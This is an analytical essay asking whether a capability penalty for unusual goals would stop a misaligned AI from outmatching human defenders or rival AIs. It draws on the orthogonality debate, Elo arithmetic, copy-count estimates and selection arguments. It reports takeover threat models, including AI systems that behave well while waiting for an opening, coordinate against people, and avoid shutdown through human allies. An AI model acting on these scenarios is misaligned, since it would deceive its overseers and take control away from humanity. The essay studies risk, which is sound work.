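# Whether a capability penalty for unusual goals still leaves an AI superhuman

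## What the penalty is and whom it is measured against

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. On this view, a brilliant AI could devote itself to counting grains of sand. Some critics answer that real systems have limited computing power and rely on shortcuts they learned in training, and that shortcuts learned for one goal may serve another badly. If the critics are right, an AI with a strange goal will be somewhat less capable than it could have been. This capability penalty makes the AI less dangerous only if it is large enough to matter to whoever is trying to stop it.

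### The thesis and its two forms

Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" in a fairly narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. These skills don't determine what an agent wants. An agent can use them to count grains of sand, calculate digits of pi or promote human welfare, and it might plan superbly even if it were unaware of every moral truth.

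Arguments about catastrophe use the thesis as a premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lays out the reasoning. Training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. If most final goals also give an agent some reason to seek power, then developers cannot be extremely confident, before they deploy a capable system, that it won't seek power. No probability for any of this follows from the thesis alone. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

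Bostrom also attaches some caveats, two of which apply to machines of limited size. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complex motivations. And for an agent to "have" a goal at all, the goal may need to be integrated with its decision-making process, which takes processing power. Bostrom classes these as weak constraints, but much of the dispute over the penalty is about whether the constraint on processing power really is weak.

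Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that an agent pursuing a given goal is possible. The strong form adds that this agent faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. The article tests the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble making paperclips in bulk, and they would still remember to grow food and eat it. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should be able to do at least as well as people who want the money. Goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, don't count against the thesis.

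The weak form is compatible with a penalty of any size. The strong form, read literally, allows no penalty. However, the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued in the article's comments over whether an agent 95% as efficient as its peers would be close enough.

The case for the strong form relies on idealised agents. Theorists can write down formulas for agents with enormous computing power, and most of these formulas allow any goal. Arbital adds that nobody knows of a reason why one could shrink such an agent to a practical size if it valued happiness but not if it valued paperclips. Stuart Armstrong argues for the same conclusion in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He says that anyone who denies that an efficient agent with a given goal can exist must also believe that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve that goal, which seems extraordinary.

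These arguments are good evidence that capable agents with unusual goals can exist, but rather poor evidence about the size of the capability penalty. The society that the aliens pay to make paperclips would do so by deliberate planning, using habits and institutions that developed for other purposes. It would succeed, but the thought experiment doesn't show whether it would do so as quickly as a society whose every habit had formed around paperclips.

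### What limited computing power changes

The usual starting point is the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) summarises it, real agents have limited information, time and computation, so they cannot optimise over every possible future and instead look for solutions that are good enough. Such an agent relies on shortcuts, which it has to get from somewhere.

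In *Orthogonality is expensive*, machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge begins with a planner built from three separate parts: a world model that predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function that ranks the predicted outcomes, and a search procedure that finds the plan with the best-ranked outcome. An engineer can replace the reward function without changing the other parts, so the planner is fully orthogonal. It is also very slow, because it has to plan from scratch at every step.

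Many systems trained by reward avoid repeated planning by learning a policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions that in effect stores the results of planning. This is called amortisation. But the stored results are specific to one reward function, so a policy that does well by reward A may do very badly by reward B. Some systems also learn only the facts about the world that bear on their own reward. When the goal changes, they cannot recover the facts they never learned.

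In this report, goal–heuristic entanglement means the dependence of learned shortcuts on the goal they were learned for. For example, a commuter who knows one route by heart drives it faster than someone with a map, and hardly has to think. Given a new address, the commuter loses the benefit of the habit, and may have learned nothing from years of driving to work about the streets on the other side of town.

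Millidge describes a trade-off curve between full flexibility and efficient specialisation, and expects different designs to fall at different points along it. A language model that reasons at length before it acts is presumably near the middle. He argues that what matters for the future is the curve's slope at the level of general capability that advanced AI will have, but he does not estimate that slope.

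Millidge's post concerns only orthogonality at runtime, meaning that a finished AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. He distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, meaning that engineers can construct an AI to optimise for any goal. Several readers objected that the orthogonality thesis had always been about design, and they have a point. A system whose training rewarded paperclips from the first day would have shortcuts that fit paperclips, and nothing in the argument implies that it would be slow. The penalty falls on a system that ends up with a goal other than the one its training rewarded. This narrows the argument but doesn't make it irrelevant, since people who worry about misaligned AI tend to have such a mismatch in mind. One reader also remarked that large models trained on human text seem good at pursuing any goal a human might plausibly have, which would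 make the range of goals that carry little penalty quite wide.

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to that remark. It concerns an agent that can achieve many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate that falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. According to the theorem, the agent's choices alone contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to actions, with an error that shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n for small δ and large n. So an agent that handles long and varied tasks well must keep a model of its environment that a narrow specialist could discard.

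This result only partly limits one source of the penalty in Millidge's argument, missing knowledge. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes and whose rules never change. It also allows the agent to remain ignorant of rare events, and a strange goal may well lead the agent into rare situations. The proof doesn't address the other source of the penalty, which is that an agent that knows its environment but has to plan how to pursue a new goal will still lose time to a rival that can act without planning.

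Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more sweeping objection in "The Obliqueness Thesis" (September 2024). Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite idea that all minds converge on the same goals as they grow more intelligent. She claims that the values and beliefs of bounded agents do not separate cleanly into a part that learning improves and a part that learning leaves alone. One of her arguments concerns ontology, an agent's stock of basic categories. An agent states its goals in terms of the things it believes exist. As it learns, those categories change, and someone has to translate the old goal into the new ones, which no known method does satisfactorily. Paperclips are a natural category for a mind at about the human level but perhaps an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of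 fundamental physics. She also argues that a goal takes less extra machinery if it reuses concepts the mind already needs.

Taylor presents these as intuitive considerations and says that arguments on both sides lack mathematical rigour. She also thinks that something like a paperclip maximiser is probably possible. If she is right, the strong form is false and some goals are less natural than others for a given mind. But her argument doesn't show how much ability a mind would lose by having a less natural goal. The loss could be half its ability or a thousandth of it.

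In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues for a crippling penalty. He claims that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that these values let them pick out what is relevant. An intelligence without such values would run into the frame problem, because it would have to consider more possibilities than any physical computer could evaluate. But the argument seems to show only that a capable system must have some learned sense of what matters in a situation. A fraudster understands very well what matters to the victim and uses that understanding to harm them. An AI could likewise use a sense of relevance learned from people to pursue a goal that people do not share.

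### Penalty and margin

The capability penalty is the performance a system loses by pursuing an unusual goal, compared with an otherwise equal system whose goal fits its learned shortcuts. A goal is unusual if it is far from those the system's training rewarded, whether or not it is harmful. For example, if training rewarded an AI for making money, ruthless money-making is close to the rewarded goal and may carry no penalty.

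The margin is the lead that a system without the penalty has over a specific opponent, so it differs from one opponent to the next. It is roughly zero over a rival AI, meaning another system of about the same generation without the penalty. It could be large over human defenders, the people who try to stop an AI from taking control, alone or in organisations and with whatever tools they have. A penalty removes the lead over an opponent only when it exceeds the margin over that opponent.

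Chess ratings make the arithmetic easy to see. On the Elo scale, the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. In an invented example, two programs have the same rating, and a strong human is rated 700 points lower. One program then takes on an unusual goal and loses 100 points. Against the other program, its D is now −100 and its expected score is about 36%. Against the human, its D falls from 700 to 600 and its expected score falls from about 98% to about 97%. Larger penalties give the following figures.

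| Points lost | Score against its former equal | Score against the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | 36% | 97% |
| 400 | 9% | 85% |
| 700 | 2% | 50% |

With a 400-point penalty, the program has no real chance against the other machine but still beats the person comfortably. The person draws level only when the penalty reaches 700 points, the program's full margin over them.

Because the example covers only a single game, it understates how much the penalty could matter in a long struggle where one mistake could be fatal. If the program had to win twenty games in a row against the human, with no draws, the 100-point penalty would cut its chance from about 70% to about 54%, so a loss that is barely noticeable in one game can add up over many. There is also no rating list for attempts to seize control of a country, and no agreed way to convert "10% less efficient" into Elo points,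 so the example can't be used to estimate the size of a real penalty. It only illustrates that the same penalty can be decisive against one opponent and trivial against another.

### Superhuman compared with whom

Whether a penalised AI is "still superhuman" depends on whom it is compared with. Armstrong defines a superhuman AI as one that exceeds the best human at all or almost all tasks. This standard is demanding, but it compares the AI with individuals, one task at a time, such as the best researcher at research and the best novelist at writing novels. No individual is the best at everything, so such an AI would outclass any single expert by a wide margin.

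People rarely face a serious threat alone, though. A team can put a specialist on each part of a problem, check one another's work and use software, including AI. In the invented ratings, suppose a team with good tools is 60 points below the program before its loss. The program would score about 59% against this team before losing 100 points and about 44% afterward. The same penalty made almost no difference against the lone human, so whether the penalized program is still superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with.

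A whole society is even harder to place on such a scale. Armstrong counts committees, institutions and corporations as agents insofar as they act like agents, so the comparison makes sense in principle. But a society can change the conditions of the contest by passing laws or cutting off electricity or money, and it can keep trying after a defeat that would stop one person or team. It can also be slow, divided and unaware that anything is wrong. An AI that surpasses every human expert could therefore have a large advantage over a society, a small one, or none.

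An AI that tried to take control would face some of these opponents and perhaps not others, and rival AI systems might fight on either side. Which opponent matters for the risk of catastrophe?

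## The view that a penalised AI would still be far above humans

Many researchers who fear misaligned AI think that human defenders are the opponents who matter most. They expect the margin over those defenders to become so large that no plausible penalty could remove it. Different authors supply different parts of the case, which fit together like this:

1. The range of human ability, from the least able adult to the greatest scientist, is narrow compared with the range of possible ability.
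2. AI systems can go far beyond the top of the human range.
3. The penalty for an unusual goal is small beside the distance that AI systems can go.
4. Therefore an AI that pays the penalty still outmatches people.

Someone who accepts this argument can grant that goal–heuristic entanglement is real and still expect people to lose.

### The narrow human range

The picture of a narrow human range comes from Yudkowsky. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts with minor differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. He adds that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, so they are poorly suited to physics. The cognitive scientist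 Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

If Yudkowsky is right that human ability spans a narrow range, a penalty will rarely determine whether an AI outperforms people. To do so, it would have to lower the AI's ability into that range or below it, and an AI that keeps improving would soon rise above the range again.

The history of AI gives this picture mixed support. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the board game Go, where programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. But professionals occupy only a small part of the human range, at the top. Programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), by the research project AI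 Impacts. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years for chess. But on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, programs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

Chess also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882. By the Elo formula, the beginner would score about one point in every 160,000 games against the record holder. The formula is not very reliable for such large rating gaps, but two people with nearly the same brain design can clearly differ enormously in strength.

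A problem with the argument is that Yudkowsky's line measures differences in design, whereas the penalty is a loss of performance. If a few tweaks separate a hopeless player from a champion, a few ill-fitting shortcuts might also greatly reduce an AI's performance. The narrow range can show that the penalty is small only if both are measured on the same scale.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) looks for ways to reconcile Yudkowsky's picture with the slow crossings. One comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who points to harmful mutations as a source of differences among people. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Large differences among people may therefore be weak evidence of how hard it is to build something better than the best of them.

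Another possibility is that the human range really is vast. The essay tentatively uses a measure of brain size adjusted for body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). The figures give no reason to prefer either comparison.

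If the range of human intelligence is vast, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross it. But a vast range would also mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that ability is easy to scale up once a suitable design exists. So evidence that the human range is vast is also some evidence that AI can go far beyond it.

AI capability may not fall on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the idea that AI progresses along a line from narrow ability through human level to superintelligence, and discusses "savant" systems that are superhuman at some tasks and far below people at others. A penalty might remove one of such a system's skills and leave the rest intact, and the damage would depend on whether its plans needed that skill. MIRI also expects weak AI systems to have a strange mixture of skills, but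 thinks strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

### How high the ceiling is

The argument that AI could far surpass humans starts with hardware. MIRI points out that a modern transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while the width of the birth canal has limited the size of human brains.

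In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations. An AI on current hardware could then still think 10,000 times faster than a human. An unusual goal that reduced this speed by nine-tenths would leave it a thousand times faster than a human.

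Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as a bound on what is physically possible, and do not predict that any system will reach it. The figure also covers only speed. Speed could help offset a penalty that makes planning slower, but it may not offset one that makes plans worse, because a very fast AI may just arrive at a bad plan sooner.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes Yudkowsky's related claim that the brain computes about six orders of magnitude less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. If the brain is much closer to the limit, machines could still think faster than people, but they would need a lot of electricity. This would lower the practical ceiling on AI capability and make it more expensive to run many copies.

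There are also limits on how far anyone can predict a complicated world. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers these limits alongside research on human expertise, and concludes that they do little to cap AI's capabilities. The upper limit therefore seems likely to be well above the human range, although how far above is very uncertain.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

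A high ceiling on AI capability supports this view only if the penalty is small by comparison. The main reason to expect a small penalty is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants to cure diseases both need to understand physics.

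Arbital argues that a paperclip agent with no curiosity would still study electromagnetism, because science helps it make paperclips. A critic might say that the agent would neglect the subject and fall behind agents that enjoy science for its own sake. This objection underestimates the agent's intelligence, because if the critic can see that studying electromagnetism is a better way to make paperclips, an agent at least as intelligent would see it too. The agent would also be patient, or pretend to be nice, because doing so leads to paperclips.

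People often work hard towards goals they don't value for their own sake. Armstrong observes that someone with a gun to their head will put great effort into whatever the gunman demands, and that the gun doesn't change their intelligence. Employees likewise carry out difficult projects that they care about only for the salary.

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* explains why adding a final goal need not require much more computation. Suppose an AI wants to build space probes to collect matter for paperclips. It needs materials for the probes, a cart to move the materials and rails for the cart, and at every level it has to avoid solutions that would spoil the larger plan. An agent that simply wants to hoard matter has almost the same work to do, because most of the effort goes into probes and rails. Checking that the plan ends in paperclips adds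 little. Even if the checks took 5% more computation, a competent agent would accept the increase, because hoarding matter without making anything from it produces no paperclips.

This view is a good answer to the claim that some goals are too strange for an intelligent agent to pursue well. It also gives some reason to expect that many learned shortcuts would still be useful if an AI's goal changed. A plan to gain power involves writing software, making money and persuading people, and developers already train AI systems to do much of that.

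But the argument from instrumental convergence is strongest for an efficient agent. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to people if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy they can think of. By definition, people can't identify a penalty that such an agent should have avoided. An agent that was also efficient relative to every other AI would have no penalty.

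The Arbital article acknowledges that no instrumentally efficient agents are known outside very limited domains. In a comment on the article, Christiano objects that an AI needn't be smarter than people in every way to raise the same safety problems. The reply was a concession that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. Dangerous systems may therefore arrive before efficient ones and, unlike them, could still carry a penalty.

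The argument leaves open how many resources an agent would need to become efficient with limited computing power. An agent can know that science would serve its goal and still be bad at science, and replacing its ill-fitting shortcuts takes resources.

In the comments on Arbital's article about the orthogonality thesis, Christiano describes one way the penalty could be large. A capable system's ordinary, medium-level behaviour may have to reflect its goals, so that there is no all-purpose behaviour that can serve any goal. He also warns that people argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%. The 5% in Arbital's example is only an illustration, so the claim that the penalty is small is plausible but unproven.

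### What numbers can make up for

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity even if no system were cleverer than a person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do anything a human can do when working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes about 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. This gives

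10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to train the AI could run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. He assumes that the AI systems coordinate against people, and argues that they could avoid shutdown by, for example, recruiting human allies to rent servers for them.

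If an unusual goal halved the efficiency of every copy and the work divided perfectly, 300 million penalised copies would do as much as 150 million unpenalised ones, and doubling the hardware would make up the loss. Even a 99% penalty would leave the equivalent of 3 million workers, more than the US armed forces. The penalty would have to exceed 99.9% before the copies did no more work than Google's staff.

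A penalised AI could also make up for lost efficiency with speed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimates in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A copy that runs at ten times human speed and loses half its efficiency would still work five times as fast as a person.

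These sums assume that a job can be split among any number of workers, and many jobs can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times the speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

A larger project might contain 1,000 months of work, 10 of which have to happen in sequence. A huge number of unpenalised copies could finish it in a little over 10 months. At half efficiency they would need a little over 20, and extra copies wouldn't help. Faster thinking could shorten the sequence, except where the copies have to wait for something outside the computer, a limit that Amodei also mentions. If the penalty led them to choose worse experiments and so need twice as many, neither more copies nor faster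 thinking would fully recover the lost time.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each unpenalised copy has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a security system, and the penalty cuts this to 0.5%. If a thousand copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 99.996% to 99.3%. If all thousand overlook the same things, they amount to a single attempt, and the chance falls from 1% to 0.5%. Real copies would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since they can work from different instructions and information.

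The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if a few companies each ran a million copies of one to three models, basically ten minds would decide almost everything. He was talking about whose values would prevail, but the same worry seems reasonable for errors. Copies with the same unusual goal would have the same ill-fitting shortcuts. Their similarity might help them coordinate, as Karnofsky's scenario requires, but it could also give them the same blind spots.

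The figure of 300 million may be too high. A system that reasons at length uses more computing power on each task, so the same machines can run fewer copies. This may not matter much. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's post, says his conclusion is plausible and probably doesn't depend on such large numbers. But more copies can't make up for an ability that every copy lacks.

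### Delay without prevention

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that because AI can eventually become far more capable than humans, it will already be so when a conflict begins. The first AI to attempt a takeover might be only slightly more capable than the people trying to stop it, even if its successors could be vastly superior. A modest penalty could then be larger than that lead, and the attempt would fail or never start.

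Suppose AI's lead over human defenders, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows by a steady amount g each year, and taking control requires a lead of M. Without a penalty, AI reaches that lead after M/g years. A level penalty removes a fixed fraction of capability once, which subtracts a fixed amount P on this scale. AI then reaches the required lead after (M + P)/g years, so the penalty delays it by P/g years.

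A growth penalty slows the rate of improvement, g. If it halves g, the same lead takes twice as long to build, and the delay grows with the size of the lead required. Under either a level penalty or a growth penalty, the dangerous system still arrives as long as progress continues. A level penalty P would prevent the danger only if AI's lead also had a ceiling C, low enough that C − P was smaller than the required lead M. If anything like Yudkowsky and Soares's bound is within reach, the ceiling is unlikely to be that low.

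The penalty might also shrink if the AI keeps learning while it pursues its new goal, because it could develop shortcuts that fit that goal. Armstrong considers a crude version of this, in which someone introduces random errors into an AI, changing its goals and making it somewhat less intelligent. Evolution or other improvements could then restore its intelligence, though he expects they would also undo part of the change in its goals.

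How much a delay is worth depends partly on how long AI stays near the human level. If it crosses that range in months, a small penalty gives people very little extra time. If progress resembles that in chess, people might have years in which AI is useful and still beatable. They could use that time to study misaligned systems that they can still contain. Institutions, which some critics consider much harder to defeat than any individual, could also prepare. In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter estimated that three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely, though another comment in the exchange expressed doubt that anyone could model that period with much confidence.

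People would also have to realise that they needed to use the time. Karnofsky expects AI systems to behave mostly well while they wait for a good opportunity, much as participants in a revolution avoid isolated, hopeless uprisings. While waiting, an AI would do the tasks its training rewarded. Its shortcuts suit those tasks, so it might show no penalty. A penalty that delayed the attempt could therefore also delay the clearest warning.

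## The view that rival AI systems would beat a penalised one

An AI that seeks control may have to compete with other AI systems as well as with people. A capability penalty too small to help human defenders could still make it lose to a rival AI. Some writers conclude that systems with pointless goals won't end up controlling the future, because systems with more useful goals will outcompete them. Even if they are right, people benefit only if the winning AI treats them better than the losing one would have.

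### The selection argument

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, makes the case at length. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't make a system moral, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist somewhere among all possible minds. He denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce one. To keep its goal as it grows more capable, he argues, a paperclip maximiser has to do at least five things:

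1. Learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to beat everyone else.
2. Keep its idea of a paperclip coherent through large changes in its picture of the world.
3. Go on treating paperclips as its final goal after it works out that the goal was an accident of training.
4. Resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable.
5. Defend its future against competitors that pursue general capability directly.

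Any contender for power has to learn physics and fend off competitors. The penalty must therefore come from keeping the goal fixed while the rest of the system changes.

Lumpenspace relies mainly on the translation problem Taylor raised, which is that a system must restate its old goal when it adopts new categories. He argues that in a struggle for control of the whole future, a system that has to keep redefining paperclips as its understanding of physics improves may lose to one that seeks power in whatever terms its current understanding provides. He goes further than Taylor and expects competition to favour systems that value intelligence itself.

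He does not estimate how much work the translation would take, and it may not take much. A system needs a new translation only when its picture of the world changes, and it can share the result among all its copies. The rival also has to translate some concepts, such as "intelligence" and "power", but it can check its definitions against results. If a change to its design makes it worse at predicting events or winning contests, that is evidence that the change was a mistake. A paperclip maximiser has no comparable test of whether its new definition of a paperclip is right.

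Arbital would reply that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather computing power in order to make paperclips. Lumpenspace concedes this but says it doesn't settle which systems will win over the long run, because competition also tests whether a system's motives hold up under reflection and surprise.

His main evidence is human history. Evolution gave people drives for food, sex and status, and people with those drives built particle colliders and invented category theory. He infers that narrow goals broaden as intelligence grows. But he also notes that people use birth control and build monasteries. Those examples show that goals can drift far from what selection favoured, and that a very capable species can continue pursuits that use up resources without helping it spread.

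### The debt to Nick Land

Much of this comes from the philosopher Nick Land, as lumpenspace acknowledges. Land starts from what the researcher Steve Omohundro called "basic AI drives", the instrumental goals that almost any agent would share, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's much stronger claim that these drives are the only real purposes. Land says nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one, and lumpenspace repeats this in almost the same words.

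Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible. For example, early humans may have explored because it helped them find food, and some of their descendants now explore for its own sake. But this history doesn't show that the resulting goals are unstable. A taste for sugar was once useful, and people still have it even though it now makes many of them ill. Developers also choose what to reward when they train an AI, so its goals need not come from a struggle for survival.

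Land's other idea is the "will-to-think", a drive to reflect and improve oneself that extends to one's own values. Taylor's *Book Review: Xenosystems* (2024), which reviews a collection of Land's blog posts, describes his view that an agent that refuses to reflect in this way chooses stupidity and will probably lose if it comes to a fight. In one of Land's thought experiments, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values unpredictably. Land thinks Gandhi must either take the pill or put something above intelligence, and he considers the second choice self-defeating. A reader objected that Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent. A paperclip maximiser could do the same, and its penalty would be whatever it lost by taking the slower route.

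Taylor thinks Land's argument works against the simple idea that intelligence should serve human values exactly as they are now, because those values need much more thought before they can be applied to the actual universe. But Land doesn't offer the argument as reassurance; according to Pollack, Land prefers a future that maximises intelligence even if human purposes, which Land calls "monkey business", are abandoned.

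### Whether selection has time to work

One reader replied to lumpenspace that selection doesn't always determine a system's final goals, especially over a finite time or when other powerful agents interfere. Some arithmetic shows how much time it might need. Suppose two systems start with equal resources, and a growth penalty makes one of them grow more slowly by a fraction p. When the rival has multiplied its resources by G, the penalised system has multiplied its own by G^(1−p), so the rival is ahead by a factor of G^p. For a tenfold lead, the rival has to grow by a factor of

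G = 10^(1/p)

The rival has to grow a hundredfold if p is 50%, but by a factor of 10^20 if p is 5%. For comparison, the Sun's total power output is about 10^13 times what humanity uses. A level penalty would never produce such a lead through growth alone, because a system that loses 5% once and then keeps pace stays 5% behind.

The calculation leaves out direct conflict, in which a small advantage might let one system destroy another. It also assumes the penalty stays the same. But if selection works mainly through faster growth, systems with unusual goals could survive for a very long time despite a small penalty.

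Selection might also favour traits other than intelligence. Another reader gave the example of ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings so well, even though they evolve slowly. Simple agents that copy themselves quickly and with few resources, and adopt one another's useful mechanisms, might beat very clever agents by being fast, numerous and varied. Someone replied in the comments that ants don't compete with people for control of the future, and that if they did, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is convincing about ants, but the objection was about agents that adapt much faster.

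A related objection is that thinking uses energy, so competition tends to remove any intelligence that uses more resources than it gains. A system that valued intelligence for its own sake might therefore waste resources on thinking it didn't need. Defenders of the selection argument reply that intelligence has so far gained more than it has used, since the most intelligent species on Earth controls most of the planet's resources. Both sides could be right at different times, because intelligence is very useful while there are new energy sources and technologies to find, and perhaps less useful once there are not.

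Lumpenspace lists some observations that would count against his view. One is highly capable models that keep the exact targets of their training even as their picture of the world changes. Another is agents that aim at intelligence but routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments. Experiments could in principle test for both, which makes his claim more useful than most in this dispute.

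### Winning once

The most serious problem for the selection argument is that a penalised system may need to win only once. If it were the first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take and keep control against all others, it could stop anyone from building the rivals that would otherwise have beaten it.

Lumpenspace calls this the real crux and admits that it could happen. He answers that the winner would still need intelligence, because it would have to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage its resources and control its own descendants, perhaps across a whole solar system. He also finds it contradictory that a system could be reflective enough to defeat everyone yet never notice that its goal is a by-product of training.

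A system could notice where its goal came from and keep it anyway, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. People who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children don't usually stop loving them. In the discussion of the essay, one reader made a similar point about physics students, who keep their tastes in art after learning that the world is nothing like they had imagined. Another reader answered that losing belief in God can greatly change a person's goals.

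The claim that an AI would need to stay intelligent after victory is more plausible, but it doesn't help people much. A paperclip maximiser that lost control after a thousand years, or gave up paperclips for some grander project, would still have taken control away from humanity. Lumpenspace acknowledges that his view would be much less comforting if one system could lock in a narrow goal before selection had time to act.

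He also concedes that an AI can be dangerous without reflecting on anything. A brittle optimiser with money, hacking skills and access to automated laboratories could cause enormous failures, and he thinks most of the near-term danger probably comes from such systems. One of them might do irreversible harm in its first year even if it had no hope of competing over centuries.

### Whether an aligned AI could keep up

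If having to translate a goal into terms of fundamental physics makes an AI less capable, this applies to good goals too. Human welfare is at least as hard to define in those terms as a paperclip. So if competition favours systems that value power or intelligence for its own sake, it disadvantages an AI that cares about people as well as one that cares about paperclips.

Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption supports the opposite conclusion. The assumption is that a group of people with aligned AI could use any strategy for influencing the long-run future about as well as an unaligned AI with similar resources could. This influence is flexible, meaning that it takes forms such as money or computing power that are useful for many different goals.

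The name comes from a proof about certain symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move, then pretend to be the second player and follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Christiano applies the same idea to resources. If people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, people could split into 99 coalitions, each the size of the AI. Each coalition could copy the AI's strategy and expect to do about as well, so people should expect to keep about 99% of the influence. They could do even better by working together to shut the AI down. If unaligned systems instead held 99%, copying their strategies would preserve only 1% for people.

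Christiano recognises several exceptions. The most important arises when people lack aligned AI, because an unaligned system can then out-think them and they can't copy that advantage. People may also care less than the AI does about the distant future and so compete less hard for influence over it. Christiano thinks this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics, but the researcher Wei Dai replied that even one such advantage could lead to the loss of much of the future's value. And some people may hand their resources to an unaligned system because they think it is a good idea at the time.

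Wei Dai also doubted that an AI could both defer to its users and copy the best strategies, because users make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will fall behind one that doesn't have to. Christiano answered that users could give a broad instruction, such as to gain influence that they can use later, and leave the choice of strategy to the AI. This seems right for users willing to delegate that much, though many may not be.

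The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* He distinguished two disadvantages that an AI with good values might have. One is the difficulty of giving an AI good values, which most alignment research addresses. The other comes from the content of the values and would remain even if alignment were solved.

His hardest example is what he calls a locust-like value system, one that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning an entire galaxy would let a civilisation reach the next one 1% faster, a system with good values and a paperclip maximiser would both refuse, because each wants to do something with the galaxy. Locusts would burn it and get to the next one first. In this contest, wanting anything besides growth is a handicap, whether that is human happiness or paperclips.

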